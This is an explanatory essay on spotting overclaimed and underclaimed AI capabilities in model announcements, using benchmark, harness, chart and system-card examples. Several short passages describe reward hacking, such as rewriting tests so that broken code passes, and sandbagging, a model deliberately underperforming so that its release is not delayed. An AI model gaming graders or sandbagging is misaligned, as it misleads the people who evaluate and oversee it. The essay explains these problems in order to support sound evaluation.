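# Detecting Overclaimed and Underclaimed Capabilities in AI Announcements and Demos

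## What a capability claim is and how it can be too high or too low

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, or cannot, do a kind of task under stated or implied conditions. "This model can fix most bugs in a large codebase" is a capability claim, and so is "this model cannot help an amateur make a nerve agent". AI developers make such claims whenever they release a model, usually in a blog post with a table of test scores, a few videos and praise from early customers. Buyers use the claims to choose products, journalists repeat them, and developers and governments rely on them to decide how much protection a model needs.

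Most of the scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. MMLU, for years the standard benchmark for language models, is a long multiple-choice exam on 57 academic subjects. Some tests yield a length of time instead of a percentage. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

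Researchers originally used benchmarks to compare methods. A training method that did better on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures to classify, tended to produce better models for other tasks too, as Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues recount in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers. Developers now use benchmarks to describe individual models. Because a general-purpose model has no single job to test, they test abstract skills such as "reasoning" and assume that the skill will carry over to whatever the customer wants done. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers adopted this kind of benchmark partly to get away from broad talk about artificial general intelligence, but such talk now rests on benchmark scores.

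### From a model to a sentence about it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post that launched the model of that name, reports a score of 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. According to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Producing and publishing a score like this takes several steps, and each can make the claim too high or too low.

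Testers must choose a model variant, which is one of several versions of a model and may differ from the one customers receive. OpenAI ran ExploitBench on Astra without its production safeguards. The version that went on sale refuses to write this sort of exploit, so most customers could not buy the one that scored 100%. Testing a version with safeguards can make a model seem less capable than it is. OpenAI left two of Anthropic's Claude models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions, so their scores would have measured the refusals.

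The variant then runs inside a harness (also called scaffolding), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. A coding assistant's harness, for instance, lets the model open files and run the program it has just changed. A poor harness can lower a good model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two memory settings raised an earlier model's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on a set of puzzle games. A harness that nobody outside the laboratory uses can just as easily make a model look too capable. Prompts, harnesses and computing budgets in benchmark runs often differ from those in real products, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) acknowledges as a limitation of its own combined capability scores.

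Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much computation a model uses to think before it answers. A user might choose low effort for a quick email and the maximum for a hard proof. OpenAI noted beneath its tables that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", so each number is the best result across the settings OpenAI tried. Someone who pays for a cheaper setting should expect the same score or a lower one.

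The tasks themselves can also make a score too high. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies of them in a model's training data, as when a student has already seen the exam paper. The flaws in ExploitBench were public, so OpenAI, worried about contamination, built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, down from 100%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because some of the new flaws may not permit a full exploit.

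The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose makers keep the questions from developers and off the public internet. Anthropic admitted in a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model on public test puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, though the scores it reported came from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. A test with unpublished questions may still not be independent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems it had used to show off its o3 model.

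The grader that scores the answers may be a person, a program or another AI model, and it can be too generous or too harsh. An early example of generous grading comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports for models to fix. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a 2024 re-analysis that removed leaked solutions and successes that weak tests had let through, after which one system's success rate fell from about 12.5% to about 4%. When grading is too harsh, the cause is often a wrong answer key. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, cite a review of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in which about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published evidence. A model that knows the subject can lose points on such questions.

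A model can also get a high score through reward hacking, which means exploiting the grader or task setup instead of doing the task. For example, it might rewrite a program's tests so that the broken program passes. The effect on a headline score may be tiny. Anthropic cut Claude Opus 4.6's score on a web-search benchmark from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

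Last, somebody writes a claim based on the score. Whether the score supports the claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry exam that a press release calls a test of reasoning might mostly measure memory. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains that an AI agent's score of 82% does not mean the agent has 82% of the intended ability, since nobody has established how the score converts into ability.

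A capability claim tends to get stronger as people repeat it. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) calls this the "meaning gap" and attributes it to both the model's makers, who generalize from a score to an ability, and the public, who then amplify what the makers wrote. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW acknowledged that it had contributed to the problem. Its launch coverage had set Astra's score beside an older model's without mentioning that the two came from different harnesses.

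### Overclaims, underclaims and lies

An overclaim puts a system's ability above what the system does under the conditions the claim implies, and an underclaim puts it below. Those conditions include which system the claim is about and who is using it, so a reader has to establish both before judging whether the claim is too high or too low. The sentence "Astra can turn known browser flaws into attacks" was an overclaim for a customer who bought the launch version, because that version refused to do it. If someone had tested only the launch version, watched it refuse, and concluded that Astra cannot write exploits, that would have been an underclaim for anyone worried about a stolen copy or about a user who finds a prompt that gets around the refusals.

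Underclaims often happen because testers put too little effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Lawrence Chan, 2024) gives a small example. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.2% on MMLU with ordinary prompting and 88.7% when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a model showed in a test and the ability it would have shown with better elicitation. In the puzzle games above, the gap was at least 25 percentage points, and nobody knows whether a still better setup would have shown it to be larger.

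A capability claim can be too high or too low without anyone lying. Chan, who works on model evaluations, thinks outright fraud is rare and that specific statements about benchmark results are almost always correct, even when the headline is misleading. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model's scores with those OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released better versions. The figures were genuine and Anthropic had a reason to use them, but many readers concluded that Opus was well ahead of the version of GPT-4 available at the time.

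In its announcement of Astra, OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". But in the company's own table, Astra scored 61.2 on the composite Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Astra led on many other tests, so one can defend the slogan by choosing what "intelligent" means, but the scores alone do not establish it.

A capability claim can be too low because the model deliberately underperformed on an evaluation, which is called sandbagging. Testers have to check for this possibility, whether the model chose to underperform or someone trained or told it to. For example, a model would be sandbagging if it answered biology questions wrongly because it expected a good score to delay its release.

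### Who gains from a high claim and who gains from a low one

Developers have ordinary business reasons to aim high in their claims, since customers want the best model, investors want to back the company that makes it, and researchers want to work there. To see how this affects the choice of tests, Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. They found that 63.2% of the benchmarks were each used by only one developer. Developers also tested their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly made themselves. Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in these announcements work less as standard measurements and more as "flexible narrative devices". That seems a fair description of the effect, but it is weaker evidence of intent, since a new kind of product may need a new test.

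*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes further and suggests that overselling has political as well as economic motives, because the people who profit most from talk of human-like reasoning also present themselves as the ones who understand the technology best. This argument from motive is a reason to check the claims, but it cannot show that any particular claim is false.

Safety rules can give companies a reason to underclaim. Several developers have set safety thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development. Finding that a model is just below a threshold can therefore save a company weeks of delay. Regulation adds to this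 incentive because a developer that can report a low risk has less to explain to a regulator. Anthropic, for example, has a compliance framework for laws and codes in California and the European Union.

It is hard to judge from outside how strong this motive is in practice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects that developers would treat an obviously risky model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically had not.

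Warnings of danger can also serve as advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is powerful. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, and *Against credulous AI hype* raised the possibility that the company was building excitement for a product that was not ready. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, but found the improvement at discovering flaws much less clear. The warning therefore had substance, though it may also have been good publicity, so identifying a commercial motive is not enough to determine whether a claim is true.

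### Dangerous abilities and the cost of each mistake

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone planning mass harm, or cause such harm by acting on its own. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, the document that comes with a model and reports its tests and safety measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects from biology and hacking to spreadsheets.

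Anthropic judged that this model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The second judgment is a rule-out claim, meaning a developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability or falls below a set threshold. Anthropic wrote that it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". Rule-out claims generally call for such caution because one success shows that a model can do something, but a model that fails might still succeed on another attempt, or with a different prompt or tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts, which makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a dangerous task.

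The way results are analyzed can also hide an ability. Chan describes a study in which OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate questions, set a stricter standard of proof for each, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that combining them gives a significant effect for the experts in the study.

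Overclaims and underclaims harm different people. An overclaim about a useful skill hurts whoever believed it. A business that buys a disappointing coding assistant will probably notice within weeks, and can cancel. Forecasters have a harder time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that public benchmarks are their main instrument for tracking progress. An inflated score therefore directly distorts their forecasts. Stanford HAI also lists misguided policy and investment among the harms.

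An underclaim about a dangerous skill can lead a developer to release a model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. The people it harms may never have used the model or read about it, and if the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, the developer cannot withdraw it. Overestimating a dangerous skill can also cause problems. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Those problems are easier to fix, since a company can loosen a filter later.

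On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. Before it was sure, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the critical threshold.

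## Comparing the wording of a claim with what was measured

The first check on a capability claim requires only the announcement and its footnotes. The reader breaks the claim into five parts: the task, the system that does it, the conditions it works under, the comparison (better than what, or as good as whom) and the level of reliability. The reader then marks which parts the published evidence covers. Announcements often leave some parts unstated, and readers can easily assume the most impressive possibility.

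Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the launch post for a model released in July 2026, quotes a customer who had the model use a workbook of client accounts to find clients who might leave, alert the right people and write a summary. "Previous models didn't pass; Opus 5 hit 100%," the customer reported. The same customer mentioned that Opus 5 had topped AutomationBench, which tests whether models can complete business tasks from start to finish, so a hurried reader could mistake 100% for the benchmark score. But OpenAI listed Opus 5 at 26.9% on AutomationBench in a comparison table that September. Both numbers can be right, because the 100% seems to refer to a single workflow rather than the whole benchmark.

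### The "AGI era"

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do any intellectual work people can do, though researchers disagree about the exact definition. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

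The headline slightly overstated what happened by attributing the phrase to OpenAI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the company is not officially calling the model AGI, and OpenAI's launch post does not call it that. The post uses the phrases "a new generation of intelligence" and, about office work, "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". The boldest claim is therefore one executive's spoken opinion, and the company's written claims are weaker.

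Here is the bold version, "Astra is AGI", split into the five items.

| Item | What the claim implies | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Anything a person can learn to do | 40 rows of scores, mostly for software, mathematics, science, security and office work |
| System | The Astra that customers use | Research or API versions, some without production safeguards |
| Conditions | Ordinary, open-ended work | Set tasks, at whichever reasoning effort scored best |
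| Comparison | People, including skilled ones | Other AI models, plus ordinary members of the public on one set of puzzle games |
| Reliability | As dependable as a competent person | Anything from 37.1% on a genetics test to 100% on ExploitBench |

None of the rows match, so a reader who accepts the claim is relying on Brockman's judgment, or on their own experience with the model, for most of it. The mismatch does not prove that Astra falls short of AGI, since the model could have abilities that nobody tested.

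The comparison with people comes from the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. OpenAI's post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. The result is impressive, but "human parity on the benchmark" here means parity with a typical member of the public in the number of actions used to play an unfamiliar game.

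ARC Prize congratulated OpenAI on a "step-function change" but declined to call Astra AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and said when it launched the games that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, while the real world is messier and more open-ended. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in its standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness and 99.9% in a second one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

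ARC Prize arguably has an interest here too, because it builds tests of the remaining gap between AI and AGI and has less to do once somebody declares the gap closed. But it published its position before Astra existed, and its point about fixed rules is easy to confirm by playing the games.

The written claim about professional work is better supported than the AGI claim, but only partly. On AutomationBench, Astra scored 41.4% and the best rival in OpenAI's table scored 31.4%, which supports "unmatched" on that test. But the model failed more than half of the tasks, so the result doesn't show that it is reliable at "handling the most demanding professional work". The phrase "state of the art" often creates the same problem, because it means only that nothing else in the comparison scored higher.

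### What a test score can stand for

The task row is usually the hardest to settle, because announcements tend to name things that nobody can measure directly. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers separates a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which they can only infer. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. If a model does arithmetic accurately, that is good evidence that you can use it as a calculator but very weak evidence that it is intelligent. The guide's questions are therefore what exactly the developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the test results support the claim.

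The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult science questions that companies have used to claim that their models reason at a graduate level. A high score shows that a model can answer questions of that kind, and Astra got 96.0% on the hardest subset. But general reasoning is a construct that includes abilities the questions don't test. The guide makes a similar point about the International Mathematical Olympiad, since expert mathematical reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. The inference is often safe for people, because a teenager who wins an Olympiad medal usually has those other abilities too, but nobody has shown that the same abilities occur together in a language model.

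Construct validity is a concept from psychology, where researchers had the same problem with personality tests. It is a matter of degree, and test makers can collect evidence for it. They can check whether the questions cover all the important parts of the ability, whether scores predict performance in real settings, and whether scores correlate with those on other tests of the same ability but not with those on tests of different abilities.

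*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford, searched 46,114 papers from the main machine-learning and language-technology conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. 29 experts then read these papers against a common questionnaire. About 22% of the benchmarks came without a definition of what they were supposed to measure. Of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about four in ten benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept.

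Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance. About half (53.4%) gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues also describe how a test that looks sensible can measure the wrong thing. Many developers use problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. The problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do very well on them and still make mistakes with the large, awkward numbers in an engineer's spreadsheet. A test can also understate a model's ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a correct answer in the wrong format gets no credit.

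These figures have limits. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes judgment. The sample consists of academic papers up to 2024, while the benchmarks in today's announcements often come from companies, though there is little reason to expect those to be better. Baack and colleagues studied the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025 and looked closely at the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. They found that many of the papers behind these tests played down construct validity and presented scores as signs of progress toward AGI.

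### Charts

Most people see the comparison in a claim as a chart, and a chart can mislead even if every number on it is correct. The simplest way to make a chart misleading is to start its vertical axis above zero. On the GPQA subset, Astra scored 96.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.6%. If the axis starts at zero, Astra's bar is 1.5% taller and the two look identical. If it starts at 94%, Astra's bar is more than three times as tall. Readers can catch this by checking the numbers on the axis before comparing the bars.

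Sometimes a chart's bars don't match its numbers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, one chart gave its 52.8% on a coding test a taller bar than the 69.1% scored by an older model, o3. *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025), from the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on better evaluation practices, collects this and more common faults, including truncated axes, cherry-picked results and missing details about how the test was run. It attributes these faults to pressure on evaluation teams, who have to produce marketing material and risk assessments at the same time and in a hurry.

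In a subtler case, Anthropic's launch post for Claude Opus 5 charts scores at each setting of reasoning effort and claims that Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a coding test. Those models include Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5, which cost twice as much. Yet the post's first paragraph claims only that Opus 5 "comes close to" Fable 5's intelligence, and Anthropic's system card states that Opus 5 is not more capable than Fable 5 overall. Latent Space's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) points out that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on most of the official benchmarks, even though the official wording put it slightly behind.

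The wording was probably more accurate than the charts. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, put Opus 5 at 159 and Fable 5 at 161, with the two level on software engineering, though some users complained that the index underrated Opus 5. Anyone who shared the charts without the text would have spread an overclaim that Anthropic had not written.

According to a footnote to the Frontier-Bench chart, when a safety filter blocked a request to Opus 5 or Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity filters to step in about 85% less often for Opus 5 than for Fable 5, so Fable 5's score may include more answers from Opus 4.8. The footnote does not give the number of blocked requests, which could be tiny. Still, the chart compares the two products with their filters on, so it can't establish which model is more capable.

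The post also relies on ratios. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the score as 30.2%, which is low even though it is triple the next-best. A reader who saw only the ratio could think the model had mastered the benchmark.

A comparison can also leave out rival models. For life sciences, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on all of its tests, and acknowledged further down that its Mythos 5 model remained stronger at biology research. Two days after the launch, the post carried no correction to any of its charts, and it is not clear that it needed one. Anthropic does sometimes correct its charts. Schmalbach recounts in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad* that the company replaced a chart for another model, Sonnet 5, and logged the reason.

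OpenAI's tables for Astra have gaps as well. Under the heading "The world's best computer use model", the post relies on three computer-use tests, but the table has no results on them for Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model. The omission may be innocent, because Anthropic had announced updates in the same week and had changed the tasks and grading when it ran Fable 5.1 on one of the tests, so that published score would not have been comparable. Even so, OpenAI needed a result for the strongest competitor to support "world's best". A post can also highlight results selectively when its tables are fairly complete. OpenAI's opening paragraphs mention three tests on which Astra scored 98% or more, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, appears only further down, where Astra got 57.2% and Fable 5.1 got 65.0%.

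### Ceilings and floors

Announcements most easily leave out reliability. A model's ceiling is the best it can do when things go well, and its floor is what it can do every time. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The second number is closer to the ceiling. Safety testers should care about the ceiling because an attacker who can try four times can keep the attempt that works. The floor matters more to a company that lets a model send invoices without checking them.

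The wording of a claim can differ considerably from what was measured. Suppose testers ask a model 100 easy questions and it answers 95 correctly, so the benchmark looks nearly solved. When they ask each question nine more times, with slightly altered wording, and give credit only if the model is right on all ten tries, it scores 80.

If the model always failed the same five questions and always got the rest right, it would score 95 both times. A drop to 80 means it failed at least once on 15 questions it had answered correctly on the first try. Those errors are harder to plan around because a user cannot simply learn which questions to avoid.

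One way to find out how well scores reflect practical use is to give models real work. Epoch AI did this with its own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and its staff graded the results by the standards they expect of one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round, in which GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task.

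The models could average 65% and still never meet the standard, because the 65% is an average share of the points on a grading sheet. A report that has most of the right facts but misses the main finding can earn two-thirds of the points, and a manager would still have to redo it. Epoch saw roughly this pattern. The models relied on existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt, had trouble identifying what was important, and preferred their own output to better work by people. But two Claude models analyzed a data center about as well as a paid contractor would.

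Epoch's trial is small and covers the work of only one research group. The graders were judging possible replacements for themselves, which could have made them strict. But the tasks existed before the test, and nobody chose them for being easy to score.

### Do narrow tests still track general progress?

A defender of benchmarks can accept all of this but argue that it matters less than it seems. No single test measures intelligence, but models that do better on one test tend to do better on others, and later models are plainly more useful than earlier ones. A narrow test could therefore indicate something about a model's intelligence, just as a thermometer indicates something about a patient's health while measuring only temperature.

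As benchmark scores have risen, AI agents have also improved at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's on paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video editing. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, though some of that gain came from better scaffolding rather than better models. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar ones in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. They add that the tasks are neatly defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

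The reply is weaker when the aim is to rank the leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch's index but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. Combining tests also hides differences that a customer, such as a programmer, would care about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the September models. Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, partly because of a record 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

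A high benchmark score does not show that a model can do a job as well as people do. In September, Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and in October it ranked first in Epoch's trial but did none of the jobs to the standard of the staff. Hong and colleagues suggest that scores and ability differ because benchmark makers usually calibrate their tests to separate new models from old ones, not to compare models with people. Benchmark makers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for the test, as schools do for the SAT.

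A rising score is therefore decent evidence that next year's models will be more useful than this year's, but poor evidence that any of them can do a particular job. Someone who needs to know that can follow Chan's advice and keep a set of problems from their own work that current models cannot help with, then try each new release on them.

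## Finding out which system produced the score

People who try a new release on their own work may get very different results from the announced ones because they are running a different system from the one the developer tested. Published scores for the same model can also differ. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's launch table listed Claude Opus 5 at 26.9% on AutomationBench, while Meta's listed it at 50.3%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubts that the model alone could explain such a gap. Meta's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was higher too, at more than double Anthropic's, so the two tables probably reflect different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring.

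Before comparing two scores, a reader should find out seven things about each:

- Which model variant ran. OpenAI's scores for "GPT-5.6 Sol" belong to the version in its API (the service through which programmers use its models) and in its coding and work products. The version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations is slightly different.
- Which harness it ran in, including the instructions. On FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message telling it to follow each project's conventions and avoid needless test files. OpenAI says the message resembles one in its coding product and that it did not tune the wording for the test.
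- Which tools it had. In early runs for Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Liu and Han threw those runs away and cut off the internet.
- Which reasoning effort it used. ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because it had little time, so the model might have scored more at maximum effort.
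- How many attempts it had at each task. Astra's 99.2% on SRE-Bench took up to four.
- What the run cost. Liu and Han found that one model cost three to four times as much in one harness as in another, on the same tasks.
- Whether customers can buy that configuration. After the Astra launch, OpenAI changed one of Sol's ExploitBench scores from 5.5% to 11.5%. TNW reports that the higher number came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell.

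Announcements rarely give all seven. ARC Prize published nearly all of them for Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, so readers can see how much each one mattered.

### Astra in two harnesses

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, sometimes with a pointer. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, explains the scoring. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model used with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

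level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and ARC Prize ends the attempt once the model has used five times the baseline number. A model that forgets what it has learned and has to explore again therefore loses credit quickly. Later levels count for more, and credit for beating the baseline is capped. Because of these rules, a score of 7.8% does not mean that the model solved 7.8% of the games.

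ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses on its semi-private games, which it keeps off the internet but has to send to developers' servers to test their models. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer built. For Astra, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense a long history into a summary, which is called compaction.

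| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (cost to the nearest $100) | Provider Adapter harness (cost to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,300) | 98.4% ($18,100) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

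OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9%, which came from running the model at high effort. According to TNW, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. Both results are real, and the difference may be chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once rather than average several runs.

Reasoning effort greatly affected Astra's score in the standard harness but hardly changed it in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. Someone who saw only the Provider Adapter results could conclude that Astra barely needs reasoning to play these games, while the standard harness results suggest that it needs a lot.

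The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% in the bottom row is odd because a model with reasoning switched off should have little hidden reasoning to keep. Most of the rise probably came from better handling of long histories. It is also odd that, in the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning does more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the standard harness carries forward. ARC Prize reports these results without explaining them.

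The better runs were also cheaper, presumably because a model that plays a game well makes fewer moves and each move costs money. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. All 12 runs exceeded the $10,000-per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

### The fair comparison with Sol

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". It did not mention that the two older models had run in the standard harness, which gives a model less help. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the model.

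Comparing Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8% is fair because both scores come from the standard harness and the semi-private games. The budgets were also similar, since The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts the cost of Sol's official evaluation at maximum effort close to $20,000. Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, a large improvement for a single generation of models.

Of the 92.1-point gap in OpenAI's table, 54.9 points remain when both models use the standard harness. The other 37.2 appear when only Astra moves to the Provider Adapter. Comparing both models in the Provider Adapter would be just as fair, but OpenAI's table has no score for Sol in that harness. The model's share of the gap might be different in that comparison, because Sol would have improved too.

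### What the two settings do

On July 29, five weeks before the Astra launch, OpenAI had published a study showing how much Sol could improve. Its researchers were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple puzzle games. They looked through its attempts and found that it spent a long time on every move and made little progress.

The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost the record of its earlier moves too.

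OpenAI's researchers changed both settings, keeping the reasoning between turns and replacing deletion with compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on those games. The scoring rule probably made the improvement larger, because it squares a ratio based on the number of actions, which amplified the gain from Sol no longer wasting actions on rediscovering the rules.

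TNW's headline attributed Astra's 99.9% to the harness and not the model, which overcorrects for OpenAI's table. Sol scored 38.3% with the same two settings. The settings let a model use what it has learned, but Astra must also have learned much more from each game than Sol did.

### Public and semi-private games

Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 99.9% are scores on different sets of games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

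ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and likely to produce lower scores. Sol's results fit the paper's description. Either way, nobody can safely convert a score on one set into a score on the other.

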